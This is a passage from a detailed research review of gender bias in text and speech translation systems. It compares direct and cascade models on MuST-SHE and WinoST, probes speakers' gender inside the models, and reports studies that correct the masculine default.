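Newer text models let researchers measure missed pronouns and the masculine default separately. Among the language models that Manna and colleagues tested in March 2026, TowerBase generally translates better than Llama 2, but the two had practically the same minimal pair accuracy (12.3% for TowerBase) and masculine default. Only TowerInstruct did better, and it did so on both measures.

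A larger study in November separated the two. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, tested five models in four languages. These are the Spanish results:

| | Both sentences of a pair correct | Masculine forms when the pronoun is *they* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct (built on Llama 2) | 43.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 20.4% | 87.4% |
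| GemmaX2 (built on Gemma 2) | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus (built on Gemma 2) | 87.0% | 92.8% |

In all four languages, TowerPlus was the best at using the pronoun to choose gender and also had the strongest masculine default. It misgenders few women when the sentence contains *she*, but uses masculine forms for nearly everyone when there is no gender cue. A strong masculine default is therefore not a sign of a weak translator. In a good translator, the default doesn't show up in WinoMT's usual scores, because the test sentences almost always contain a cue.

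The same study provides the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. The researchers identified the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that gave the most weight to the pronoun while the model was writing the occupation. They switched these heads off one after another and recorded whether the model then favoured a masculine or a feminine article. They used only cases the intact model had got right. In each of the three languages, they switched off fewer than 3% of the heads.

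With 4 of its 1,024 attention heads switched off, TowerInstruct changed the feminine article to the masculine in 74% of the Italian sentences about women, but the masculine to the feminine in only 10% of those about men. With 7 of its 672 heads switched off, TowerPlus made these changes in 27% and 0.6% of sentences. Switching off randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. When these models lose access to the pronoun, they default to the masculine, as weak translators are argued to do.

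The researchers chose heads that attend directly to the pronoun, but the information may also travel by other routes. This could explain why TowerPlus changed its answer less often. The researchers also can't rule out that masculine cues depend on other parts of the model. And switching off a component isn't the same as failing to recognise *she* in a recording. Still, there is some evidence of a similar default in speech systems. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a speech translation model's predictions from text alone strongly favour masculine forms, but that the audio can override them.

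### What differences between systems show about cause

BLEU and ΔG were correlated at WMT 2020, but poor translation did not necessarily cause the larger gaps. Training on more data may both improve a system's translation and teach it rarer feminine forms. CUNI-DocTransformer, the best Czech system, was trained on whole documents instead of separate sentences, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this helped it connect pronouns with people. Document-level training may also have improved its general quality. In that case, quality would rise and the gender gap would shrink without either causing the other.

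Combining languages can also create a correlation that does not hold within any one of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) compared two widely used text models, OPUS-MT and M2M100, and measured quality with COMET, a score from a model trained to predict human ratings.

| | COMET, OPUS-MT | COMET, M2M100 | Gender accuracy, OPUS-MT | Gender accuracy, M2M100 |
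|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.9 | 72.1 | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| French | 83.6 | 73.1 | 64.3% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 79.4 | 58.6 | 48.6% | 48.5% |
| Ukrainian | 70.8 | 52.9 | 45.3% | 47.8% |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that better models tend to be less biased when the sentence contains a gender cue. In the OPUS-MT columns, translation quality and gender accuracy fall together from one language to the next. But the languages differ in more than translation quality. For example, some Russian feminine occupation names sound rude, so translators often use the masculine for women. Within each language, M2M100 scored 10 to 21 COMET points lower than OPUS-MT, but its gender accuracy was higher in Spanish and Ukrainian, lower in French and the same in Russian.

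The relationship changed again for sentences with *they*, where a fair model should be less certain about gender than when it has a cue. To measure certainty, the researchers drew 128 translations of each sentence and calculated how much they varied. When the gender was open, translations from the Spanish and French models, which translate better, varied less, while those from most of the Russian and Ukrainian models varied more, as they should. Yet within the Russian and Ukrainian models, the best-translated sentences typically showed the desired pattern most strongly. A comparison between models is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one model improved.

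A convincing test for speech would vary only how well a system recognises and translates it. Comparing successive versions of one model, such as Meta's SeamlessM4T, comes closer to this than comparing rival systems, although developers usually change several things between versions.

The 2020 speech system had a much smaller ΔG in every language than equally inaccurate text systems such as SYSTRAN. If it had missed pronouns and defaulted to the masculine, its ΔG should have been similar to theirs. In German, its ΔG was 1.7, compared with 34.5 for both SYSTRAN and a WMT 2020 baseline system with an accuracy of 49.5%. Its German errors must therefore have come mainly from lost nouns or from wrong guesses in both directions. In the other three languages, its ΔG is compatible with a masculine default, but a weaker one than SYSTRAN's.

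## Direct and cascade systems compared on natural speech

Bentivogli and colleagues published a better-controlled comparison three months before Costa-jussà and colleagues released WinoST. They built a direct system and two cascades, ran all three on the same recordings, and measured BLEU on the same sentences they used to test gender translation. Their figures are detailed enough to calculate how many gender-marked words each system missed.

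### One recording, two reference translations

Their test set, MuST-SHE, consists of real sentences from TED talks. To find suitable ones, they first read 2,500 sentence pairs from MuST-C and noted where the translator had to choose a gender. They then turned the agreement rules of Italian and French into search patterns, added lists of adjectives for people and more than 1,000 English occupation names, and checked the results by hand. This gave them 1,062 segments for Italian and 1,074 for French, spoken by 273 people, with 696 segments common to both languages. About half the segments in each language need feminine forms. The test set has since grown, and the project page, FBK's *MuST-SHE*, lists 3,367 segments including Spanish. (FBK is the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the Italian institute where many of these researchers work.)

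In 560 of the Italian segments, the speakers refer to themselves and only the voice indicates their gender. In the other 502, the words indicate gender. In about half of those 502, the speaker and the person mentioned have different genders, so a system that chose gender from the speaker's voice alone would get many of them wrong.

Each segment also has a second reference translation with the gender swapped. Two linguists wrote these swapped versions independently. Their versions differed in about 11% of cases, all because of oversights, which the linguists corrected. Because the two references differ only in gender, any difference between a system's scores against them is due to gender.

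### How far a cascade can stand in for text translation

The basic cascade is the closest thing to a text system in Bentivogli and colleagues' study, which did not test one on human transcripts. The cascade's second half is an ordinary text translation system trained on hundreds of times more sentence pairs than the direct system. It has no access to the speaker's voice, and its input contains speech recognition errors.

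To make the cascade more robust to these errors, the researchers adapted the recogniser on half of the MuST-C recordings, used it to transcribe the other half, and fine-tuned the translation system on a mixture of human and automatic transcripts. This raised BLEU by more than 2 points, but the cascade was probably still well behind text translation. A text system that Gaido and colleagues ran on MuST-SHE later in 2020 scored 33.6 BLEU for Italian and 39.6 for French, compared with 24.1 and 32.2 for the cascade. The two studies used different translation models, so recognition errors may account for only part of the difference.

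Poor recognition could also remove content cues. Some evidence on this comes from German, where researchers tested text systems and cascades on the same 200 TED segments. Savoldi and colleagues (2023) scored the 11 text systems. *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) added the audio and scored 13 cascades from a speech translation competition. The table gives the lowest and highest result in each group. All rows except the first show conditional gender accuracy.

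| | 11 text systems, 2023 | 13 cascades, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67–77% | 70–75% |
| Feminine, content cue | 81–87% | 85–88% |
| Masculine, content cue | 75–81% | 79–83% |
| Feminine, speaker herself | 11–50% | 39–68% |
| Masculine, speaker himself | 84–100% | 65–87% |

The cascades did at least as well as the text systems on words with a content cue, so recognition errors can't have removed many cues. On words about the speaker, the cascades used feminine forms more often for both women and men, which suggests a weaker masculine default rather than the use of information about who was speaking. These speaker results are uncertain because they rest on only 35 feminine and 38 masculine words. The comparison is also limited because the cascades were newer than the text systems and came from different developers.

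A good modern cascade therefore seems to behave much like a text system when the sentence contains a cue. The 2020 recogniser was probably less accurate, so the older cascade may have lost more cues than the modern ones did. If so, the direct system would have compared less favourably on these words with a true text system than it did with the older cascade.

### BLEU against the correct and the swapped references

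The basic cascade translated better than the direct system, scoring 2.6 BLEU points higher on MuST-SHE in Italian (24.1 to 21.5) and 4.3 higher in French (32.2 to 27.9). But when Bentivogli and colleagues scored the same translations against the gender-swapped references, each system's score fell by 1.8 points in Italian and 2.1 in French. By this measure, the direct system handled gender as well as the cascade despite its lower translation quality.

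The second cascade received a tag with the speaker's gender before each transcript. Its BLEU scores against the correct references were about the same as the basic cascade's, 23.8 in Italian and 32.2 in French, so ordinary BLEU did not show that the tag had helped. Against the swapped references, it lost 2.9 points in Italian and 3.6 in French because its output matched the correct gender more often.

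Because gender barely affects BLEU, the researchers also counted the marked words individually.

### The French deficit disappears

The first two columns below, published by Bentivogli and colleagues, show the share of marked words that each system produced in the correct gender and in the opposite gender. The last two columns, coverage and conditional gender accuracy, are calculated from the first two and do not appear in the paper.

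| | Correct gender | Opposite gender | Coverage (derived) | Conditional gender accuracy (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, direct | 43.3% | 16.4% | 59.7% | 72.5% |
| Italian, cascade | 41.1% | 17.5% | 58.6% | 70.1% |
| Italian, cascade with gender tag | 48.0% | 10.4% | 58.4% | 82.2% |
| French, direct | 46.0% | 19.0% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| French, cascade | 49.6% | 20.5% | 70.1% | 70.8% |
| French, cascade with gender tag | 57.2% | 11.3% | 68.5% | 83.5% |

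The researchers subtracted the second column from the first and concluded that the direct system did better than the basic cascade in Italian and worse in French. In French, the direct system got 3.6 points fewer of the marked words right. It also got fewer of them wrong, because it produced 5 points fewer of them in total, counting both genders. Both systems put 70.8% of the marked words they produced in the correct gender.

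In Italian, the direct system leads by 2.4 points. Each system covered about 1,150 Italian words, and chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points in samples of that size. The results are best read as a tie in both languages.

Splitting the words by gender hardly changes this. For feminine words, conditional gender accuracy was 59% for the direct system and 58% for the cascade in Italian, and 59% and 60% in French. For masculine words, it was 84% and 81% in Italian, and 80% and 79% in French. One entry in the original table is misleading. It gives the direct system's correct-minus-wrong difference for French feminine words as 13.8 points, slightly ahead of the cascade's 13.4. But the correct and wrong shares in the same row are 35.8% and 25.0%, a difference of 10.8 points, and the paper's breakdown by type of cue fits those shares. The direct system was therefore behind the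 cascade on this measure.

The derived coverage may be slightly too high for all three systems. A search for *una* in an Italian translation can match the article of another noun, and if the output contains both *un* and *una*, the same marked word may count once as correct and once as wrong. Conti and colleagues left articles out of their analysis of MuST-SHE because they are so common in both genders.

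### Opposite differences behind the tie

The direct and cascade systems tie overall but differ widely on words with a content cue and on words about the speaker. Bentivogli and colleagues also published separate counts for these two groups. The next table shows conditional gender accuracy for each group, again derived from the published shares.

| | Italian, direct | Italian, cascade | Italian, tagged cascade | French, direct | French, cascade | French, tagged cascade |
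|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine, content cue | 66% | 76% | 75% | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Masculine, content cue | 83% | 83% | 84% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| Feminine, speaker herself | 50% | 32% | 81% | 46% | 35% | 88% |
| Masculine, speaker himself | 87% | 77% | 94% | 86% | 79% | 93% |

On feminine words with a content cue, the direct system scores about 9 points lower than the basic cascade in both languages. Missing words can't explain this, because the calculation excludes them. On masculine words with a cue, the two systems are within about 2 points of each other. The direct system therefore has a much larger gap between masculine and feminine words: 17 points compared with the cascade's 7 in Italian, and 8 compared with 1 in French.

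One would expect this from a system that misses more gender cues and defaults to masculine forms. Bentivogli and colleagues attributed it to the direct system's much smaller training set. That is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effects of training data and audio input. The system may also have used masculine forms for a woman because the person talking about her had a male voice. The published results don't show how often the speaker and the person mentioned differed in gender in these errors.

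When speakers refer to themselves, the direct system is more accurate than the cascade, by 18 percentage points in Italian and 11 in French for women, and by 10 and 7 points for men. In Italian, the direct system used feminine forms for 50% of the women's words and 13% of the men's, compared with 32% and 23% for the cascade. The direct system evidently used some information from the voice, because a weaker masculine default alone would have improved its results for women but worsened them for men. The cascade's smaller difference between women and men presumably comes from what they talked about, since it translates only from a transcript.

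Even so, the direct system misgendered women about half the time when they spoke about themselves. The tagged cascade did better because it was given the speaker's gender.

The tag did not help with content cues, and the researchers thought it might have done harm. The share of feminine words translated correctly fell by about 2 points in each language, from 48.9% to 46.9% in Italian and from 56.3% to 54.2% in French. They suggested that the speaker's gender confused the system when it differed from the gender of the person mentioned. The derived figures don't support this. Conditional gender accuracy barely changed, from 75.7% to 75.2% in Italian and from 78.3% to 78.6% in French, so the share fell because the tagged cascade produced fewer of the words.

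The 18-point difference between the direct system and the basic cascade is reliable, but the other differences between them are only moderately so. Each system covered only about 300 feminine words with a content cue in each language, and chance could produce a difference of around 7 points between samples of that size. For women speaking about themselves, the samples are smaller and the margin is around 9 points. The true margins are wider, because a system often gets the marked words in a sentence all right or all wrong. The French results don't independently confirm the Italian ones, since the two languages share most of their recordings.

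The two systems tie overall partly because MuST-SHE has roughly equal numbers of segments with and without a content cue. The direct system would have looked more biased than the cascade on a test made up only of sentences like WinoST's, which always contain a pronoun, and less biased on a test of people talking about themselves.

### Letters, training data and design

The systems also differed in how they divided text, which is unrelated to audio. The direct system wrote its translations one letter at a time, while the cascade used a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments. Gaido and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a proper comparison needs both systems to use the same method.

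For words that women used about themselves, the newer direct systems that built their output from word fragments were about as accurate as the cascade, while those that built it letter by letter were about as accurate as the earlier direct system. Much of the earlier system's lead over the cascade for women may therefore have come from writing letter by letter.

In Italian, the fragment-based system probably kept some of the advantage over the cascade. It used feminine forms for only about 12% of the men's words, compared with 23% for the cascade, so it still told men and women apart better. In French, the figures were 25% and 21%, and the advantage disappeared. These systems had less training data than the 2020 system, so the comparison is rough.

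Translating letter by letter can't explain why the direct system did worse on feminine words with a content cue. In the 2021 experiments, this method also helped with those words, so without it the direct system would probably have been further behind.

Newer direct systems had the same weakness. In *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) trained a more modern model on MuST-C alone. With a content cue, the model got 65% of feminine words right in Italian, 69% in French and 64% in Spanish, compared with 81% to 85% of masculine words. The Italian and French figures for feminine words are almost the same as in 2020.

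None of these studies reports gender scores for a cascade trained on as little data as the direct system. Bentivogli and colleagues quote BLEU scores for earlier systems trained only on MuST-C, where the cascade led the direct system by 2.1 points in Italian and 1.0 in French on the standard MuST-C test. With their own systems, which had extra training data, the cascade's lead on that test was 5.9 and 4.5 points. Most of the difference in quality thus seems to have come from the cascade's additional text. Whether the same is true of the missed feminine forms is an open question.

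Design also matters a great deal for words about the speaker. Conti and colleagues examined two kinds of direct system trained on the same MuST-C data. One got 39% to 50% of the feminine words right, depending on the language, and the other got 77% to 81%. This difference is larger than the one between the direct system and the cascade in 2020, so the result for a single direct system is weak evidence about direct translation in general.

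### A better translator that misgendered more women

Researchers now routinely use the derived scores above. Gaido and colleagues introduced them in December 2020, five months after the first MuST-SHE results. The official scoring script now reports both, according to Fucci and colleagues. By 2024, Savoldi and colleagues were calling this approach the "original MuST-SHE evaluation protocol", although the original paper had scored its systems differently.

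The 2020 study also includes the text system that the first comparison lacked, though only for words about the speaker. Gaido and colleagues wanted a direct system good enough for practical use, and they trained it in three steps. It learned first from recordings paired with machine translations of their transcripts, and then from speech with human translations. In both steps, it also learned to match the probabilities that a text translation system gave to each possible next word. This technique, called knowledge distillation, lets a speech system benefit from the text system's larger training set. In the third step, the direct system trained on the human translations without distillation.

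On the standard MuST-C test, the finished system scored 0.3 BLEU points higher than Bentivogli and colleagues' best cascade for Italian and 4.8 higher for French. The table shows BLEU on MuST-SHE and conditional gender accuracy on words about the speaker. The last two systems, described below, also receive the speaker's gender.

| | BLEU, Italian | BLEU, French | Feminine, Italian | Feminine, French | Masculine, Italian | Masculine, French |
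|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text system (the teacher) | 33.6 | 39.6 | 16% | 16% | 88% | 90% |
| Direct, after two steps | 23.6 | 32.0 | 21% | 27% | 85% | 79% |
| Direct, finished | 27.5 | 34.3 | 34% | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| One direct system with a gender tag | 26.2 | 34.1 | 70% | 66% | 64% | 75% |
| Separate direct systems for women and men | 27.8 | 34.6 | 80% | 79% | 95% | 94% |

The text system had the best overall translation quality but was the worst at translating words that refer to female speakers, making about five out of six of them masculine. The direct system learned much of this bias from the text system, its teacher, and lost some of it in the third step. The finished system still got only about a third of these words right, while the direct system of Bentivogli and colleagues, a much weaker translator, had got about half right. Gaido and colleagues concluded that imitating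 the text system had improved general quality but made gender translation worse.

In their Italian figures, counting missing words as errors would also have reversed the result. The text system covered 64% of the marked words and the finished direct system 56%. Among the words each system produced, the direct system had the higher gender accuracy, at 56.3% to 51.5%. Multiplying coverage by this accuracy puts the text system ahead, with 32.8% of all marked words correct to the direct system's 31.6%.

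### Direct systems that know the speaker's gender

Gaido and colleagues then gave the finished system the speaker's gender, which it had previously had to infer. In their first approach, they added a gender tag, as in the tagged cascade. Attaching the tag to the start of the translation worked better than attaching it to the audio or to every word of the translation. In their second approach, they fine-tuned one copy of the system on talks by women and another on talks by men.

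Both approaches roughly doubled accuracy on feminine words. The single system with a tag did so but made more errors on masculine words, especially in Italian, where accuracy on them fell from 80% to 64%. The separate systems improved on both genders with the same BLEU scores. Using all the men's talks instead of a balanced selection made little difference to either approach.

The tag worked fully in some translations but only partly in others. For a woman who said "In one, I was the classic Asian student", the ordinary system wrote the all-masculine *il classico studente asiatico*, while both informed systems wrote *la classica studentessa asiatica*. But for "As a researcher, a professor", both informed systems produced the feminine *chercheuse* in French and then the masculine *professeur*. Articles and adjectives must agree with their noun, but two separate nouns don't have to agree with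 each other, so the system chose a gender for each.

To test whether the systems would follow the tag when the voice suggested another gender, the researchers gave each recording the opposite gender label. They simulated this mismatch because MuST-C contains almost no speakers whose voices would mislead a system. The single system with a tag produced the requested gender only 38% to 56% of the time. The separate systems did better. The one for men produced masculine forms for 94% of the words in women's recordings, and the one for women produced feminine forms for 65% of the words in men's recordings in Italian and 60% in French.

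Separate systems require translated speech with gender labels, which is scarce. Fucci and colleagues found a way to do without it for the gender adjustment. They observed that a decoder learns, from its training translations, which words tend to follow which others, and that this knowledge favours the masculine. To estimate it, they ran the decoder with an average of the encoder's output in place of a real recording. They also trained two small language models on written sentences, one on sentences by people who refer to themselves in the feminine and one on the masculine equivalent. When translating, the system chooses the translation *y* of a recording *x* that maximises

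log *p*(*y* | *x*) − *a* · log *p*ᵢₙₜ(*y*) + *b* · log *p*ₑₓₜ(*y*)

where *p*ᵢₙₜ is the decoder's own expectation, *p*ₑₓₜ is that of the language model for the speaker's gender, and the weights *a* and *b* control how strongly each counts. The researchers tuned the weights for gender accuracy and BLEU together, and the best values were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4.

For women speaking about themselves, this raised conditional gender accuracy from 46% to 77% in Spanish, from 52% to 79% in French and from 50% to 75% in Italian, about as much as separate systems achieve. BLEU stayed the same in French and fell by 0.4 points in Spanish. Translation became about 40% slower. On feminine words with a content cue, accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points, to between 67% and 70%.

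## Whether the speaker's voice changes the comparison

Speech and text systems do different tasks when they translate a sentence such as "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", although comparisons between them usually assume that the task is the same. A text system has no evidence of the speaker's gender, and *ConGA* (2026) found that two language models translating written text default to masculine forms when the source gives no cue. A direct speech system receives the speaker's voice, which can correct this default. When the sentence is about somebody else, however, the voice can cause errors that no text system would make.

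The speaker's voice can therefore change a speech system's gender scores even if its translation quality stays the same. The size of this effect depends on whether the system keeps information about the voice and uses it when choosing words.

### Which systems keep the speaker's gender

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, looked for the speaker's gender in the internal states of three speech translation systems. They used probes, small classifiers that predict whether the speaker is a woman or a man from the numbers a system computes for a recording. They trained the probes on 5,061 TED recordings, half of them by women, and tested them on the part of MuST-SHE in which speakers refer to themselves. Random guessing would score about 50.

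One system is an ordinary encoder–decoder trained on MuST-C. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to an existing text translation model through an adapter, much as SpeechLLMs do. The table shows averages over Spanish, French and Italian. The last two columns give conditional gender accuracy on words that speakers used about themselves.

| | Probe score before adapter | Probe score, final states | COMET | Feminine | Masculine |
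|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | no adapter | 94.6 | 74.8 | 78.5% | 92.3% |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 83.9 | 50.7% | 74.9% |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 80.4 | 14.3% | 90.3% |

The encoder–decoder preserved information about the speaker's gender almost perfectly. In the other two systems, the speech encoder kept some of this information, but the adapter removed most of it. The way such systems learn plausibly explains this loss. For example, ZeroSwot's training brings the representation of a recording closer to that of the written sentence, which is the same whoever says it.

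The encoder–decoder was the weakest translator of the three but by far the most accurate on women's words about themselves. It used feminine forms for 79% of the women's words and 8% of the men's. ZeroSwot still distinguished the two groups to some extent (51% and 25%), while the speaker's voice made little difference to SeamlessM4T's output (14% and 10%). The text system that Gaido and colleagues used as a teacher in 2020 got 16% of women's words right in Italian and French, so SeamlessM4T behaved much like a text system on these sentences.

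Differences in coverage don't explain the ranking. The encoder–decoder covered the fewest marked words, 58% compared with 68% for ZeroSwot and 62% for SeamlessM4T. Even if every missing word counted as an error, the encoder–decoder would still rank first, with 50% of all marked words correct, compared with 43% for ZeroSwot and 33% for SeamlessM4T. One of the researchers also read the Italian translations that the automatic score had left out and judged their gender by hand where possible. Adding these cases changed no accuracy figure by more than 3 points.

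Across the three systems and three languages, probe scores accounted for 99% of the variation in gender accuracy. This figure is less conclusive than it sounds because the nine results come from only three systems, which also differ in size, training data and design. The drop in probe scores within ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T is better evidence that adapters remove the information, but it doesn't show that the missing information caused the masculine translations.

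### How the audio overrides a masculine preference

Conti and colleagues changed the input to see how this affected the translation. They studied what appears to be the same encoder–decoder and a second system, trained on the same data, that uses a newer type of encoder called the Conformer.

They first measured the probabilities the decoder gave to masculine and feminine forms without any audio, by replacing the encoder's output with zeros. The masculine form made up 68% to 71% of the test words' occurrences in the training translations, depending on the language. Without audio, the encoder–decoder model gave the masculine form 73% to 81% of the two forms' combined probability, exaggerating the imbalance in its training data.

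The audio often reversed the decoder's preference for masculine forms. For 70% to 78% of the feminine forms the system wrote, the decoder favored the masculine form without audio. In one Italian example, a woman says she has "become" something, which requires *diventata* rather than *diventato*. The decoder gave the masculine form a probability of 85% without the recording, but gave the feminine form 99% with it.

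The Conformer system had a weaker masculine preference, at 63% to 64%, yet it misgendered far more women than the encoder–decoder. Its choices depended more on the decoder's learned preferences and less on the recording. The strength of a system's masculine default is therefore a poor guide to how often it misgenders women who talk about themselves, because a system with a strong default may also use the speaker's voice well.

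To find which parts of a recording mattered, the researchers divided its spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each moment and frequency, into small regions. They masked different regions and recorded how the probabilities of the two gender forms changed. In 37% to 47% of the examples, masking the most influential 20% or less reversed the gender. The analysis covers only these examples, so the mechanism behind the rest is less certain.

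In the reversed examples, the most influential word was often a word for the speaker, such as "I", "my" or "me". This was true of 43% to 54% of the examples for the encoder–decoder, but only 15% to 20% for the Conformer system. A spoken "I" shows that the sentence is about the speaker and carries the sound of their voice, so it can indicate the speaker's gender, much as *she* in written text indicates that the developer is a woman.

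In earlier studies, including the one that introduced MuST-SHE, researchers had assumed that systems rely on pitch. Conti and colleagues found the strongest influence at higher frequencies, in the range of the first two formants. These resonances of the vocal tract distinguish one vowel from another and also tend to differ between women and men. Pitch may still contribute, since nearly all the reversals involved masking at least part of the pitch range.

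Masking reversed 52% to 67% of the encoder–decoder's feminine forms but only 19% to 25% of its masculine ones. This is what one would expect if the system writes masculine forms by default and needs evidence from the voice to write feminine ones.

### A default inherited from machine translations

Training data, like adapters, can lead a speech system to ignore the speaker's voice. Large speech translation systems often learn from machine translations of transcripts, which carry over the text system's masculine default. Thousands of training examples then pair women's voices with masculine words, so the speech system learns not to use the voice when choosing gender.

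Microsoft researchers measured this effect in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025). They trained a system on about 75,000 hours of English speech, with Spanish and Italian translations from Microsoft's text translation service. The system had no adapter or ready-made text model inside it, yet it got only about one in ten of the women's words about themselves right.

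The researchers then corrected a small part of the training data. They selected 2 million sentences containing words such as "I" and "my", half from women and half from men, and had GPT-4 rewrite the words that referred to the speaker in each gender. When tested on other sentences, GPT-4 chose the right forms 93% to 94% of the time. The researchers trained the speech system further on a mixture of these corrected translations and unchanged ones. The table shows conditional gender accuracy before and after this training.

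| | Women about themselves | Men about themselves | Words with a content cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, before | 10.1% | 98.6% | 80.5% |
| Spanish, after | 87.1% | 96.9% | 82.1% |
| Italian, before | 8.8% | 96.6% | 77.1% |
| Italian, after | 84.7% | 96.1% | 80.2% |

Accuracy for women rose by more than 75 points in both languages, with little loss for men. BLEU on the women's sentences increased from 32.6 to 36.5 in Spanish and from 24.7 to 27.2 in Italian. On the men's sentences, it changed by less than a point. The 2 million corrected sentences were about 2% of the original 90 million.

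The improvement may not come entirely from the corrected translations. During the additional training, the researchers also trained the encoder to predict the speaker's gender. This helped more when unchanged translations made up a larger share of the mixture than the 20% they finally used, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the corrected translations.

The study also tested two other large systems on the same kind of sentence. In Spanish, Nvidia's Canary got 10.8% of women's words right and SeamlessM4T got 2.5%. Fucci and colleagues measured 12.1% for SeamlessM4T in Spanish, perhaps because they used a different version of the model or more of the test set. By either figure, SeamlessM4T almost always writes the masculine.

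These results leave two explanations for SeamlessM4T. Its adapter removes much of the information about the speaker, and it was trained to imitate a text translation system. Microsoft's baseline shows that training on machine translations can produce the same default without an adapter. Neither study tested whether corrected translations would train a system with an adapter to preserve the speaker's gender.

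Developers can also correct the output of an existing system. According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore built a tool that checks translations and replaces masculine verb forms in women's speech. It works on translations into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, where verbs can show the speaker's gender, and raised accuracy for women to as much as 98.9% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi.

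### When the topic contradicts the voice

A system may retain information about the speaker's gender and still choose the wrong form because of what the speaker says. For each language, Fucci and colleagues found 33 to 38 cases in which the probe correctly identified a woman from the encoder–decoder's internal states but the system wrote a masculine form. They found only 2 to 4 cases per language in which the system wrote a feminine form for a correctly identified man. Some errors involved occupations or roles associated with men. For example, when a woman said she had been a goalkeeper, the system translated the word as the masculine *un gardien* in French. In another case, a man spoke of "the woman who wanted to know me as an adult", and the system translated "adult" as the feminine *adulta* in Spanish, apparently because the sentence mentions a woman.

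In September 2026, Liu, Mitra and colleagues tested this kind of conflict systematically in *Voice or Stereotype?*, using five models that take speech as input and answer in speech. They had a language model write first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin with no grammatical or other explicit sign of the speaker's gender. A third of the passages covered stereotypically masculine topics, a third feminine and a third neutral. A male and a female synthetic voice read each passage, which gave 180 recordings. Among other tasks, each model had to say in one word whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The table shows how often each model was wrong.

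| | Topic fits voice | Neutral topic | Topic contradicts voice, English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |

GPT-4o-audio was wrong in about 90% of cases where the topic contradicted the voice, averaged over the three languages. All five models became more likely to answer "female" as the topic became more feminine, with the voice held constant.

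The abstract's conclusion that every model decides the speaker's gender from the content and not the voice is too strong, because Kimi-Audio made no errors in English or Spanish even when the two conflicted. Liu and colleagues argue that the low error rates when topic and voice agree show that the models can use the voice, but a model that considered only the topic would do well on those recordings too. The neutral passages are better evidence. Gemini was wrong on only 3% of them, so it evidently could use the voice, whereas GLM-4-Voice was close to guessing.

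The study's translation task went only into English and kept the first person, so the translations contained no gendered pronouns and the study doesn't directly measure gender in translation. Answering a question about a voice is also different from choosing the gender of an Italian adjective. But the results show that a stereotype can override the speaker's voice even when the model has access to it, which a test with a single voice could not reveal.

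Other work on recent models also distinguishes between having information about the speaker's gender and using it. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested whether SpeechLLMs could name the perceived gender of speakers in 180 recordings. Qwen3-Omni was right 98.3% of the time and OmniVinci 78.3%. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that grade translations by giving them the recording and two translations that differed only in the speaker's gender. None reliably preferred the correct translation, although a probe could recover the speaker's gender from the internal states of several models. Developers who use such scores to choose between speech systems may therefore not notice if one misgenders women.

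### What one woman's voice could do to WinoST scores

The same woman read every sentence in the WinoST recordings. Costa-jussà and colleagues said that bias related to the speaker's gender was outside the scope of their test, and they left recordings by other speakers to future work. The text systems in their comparison received no audio, so the reader's voice could affect only the speech system's scores.

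A small calculation shows which scores it could change. Suppose a system uses the pronoun in half the sentences and guesses in the rest. When it ignores the voice, it guesses feminine for 60% of people in female-dominated occupations and 20% in male-dominated ones. Suppose also that a woman's voice raises both figures by 20 points and a man's voice lowers both by 20. On a balanced test in which the system always produces a recognisable noun, the scores would be:

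| | Men correct | Women correct | Overall gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice ignored, as in a text system | 80% | 70% | 75% | 2.5 | 20 |
| Read by a woman | 70% | 80% | 75% | −2.5 | 20 |
| Read by a man | 90% | 60% | 75% | 7.7 | 20 |

The speaker's voice changes only ΔG. The woman's voice hides the masculine default and even produces a slight preference for feminine forms, while a man's voice makes the default look stronger. Overall gender accuracy stays the same because for each additional woman who gets the right form, a man gets the wrong one. ΔS stays the same because the voice affects both kinds of occupation equally.

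If the reader's voice influenced the 2020 speech system, it most likely reduced ΔG and made the system look fairer to women than it would have with a male reader. This possible effect casts the most doubt on the finding that the system's ΔG was smaller than the text systems' in 13 of 18 comparisons. The voice is less likely to explain the system's lower overall accuracy.

Accuracy could still change if, for example, the system already gets nearly all sentences with *she* right. A female voice then can't improve them much, but it could override *he* in some of the other sentences and lower overall accuracy. ΔS could change if the voice influenced some occupations more than others. The reader's voice could also affect every score by being easier or harder to recognise. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that speech recognisers have made more errors on women's voices than on men's.

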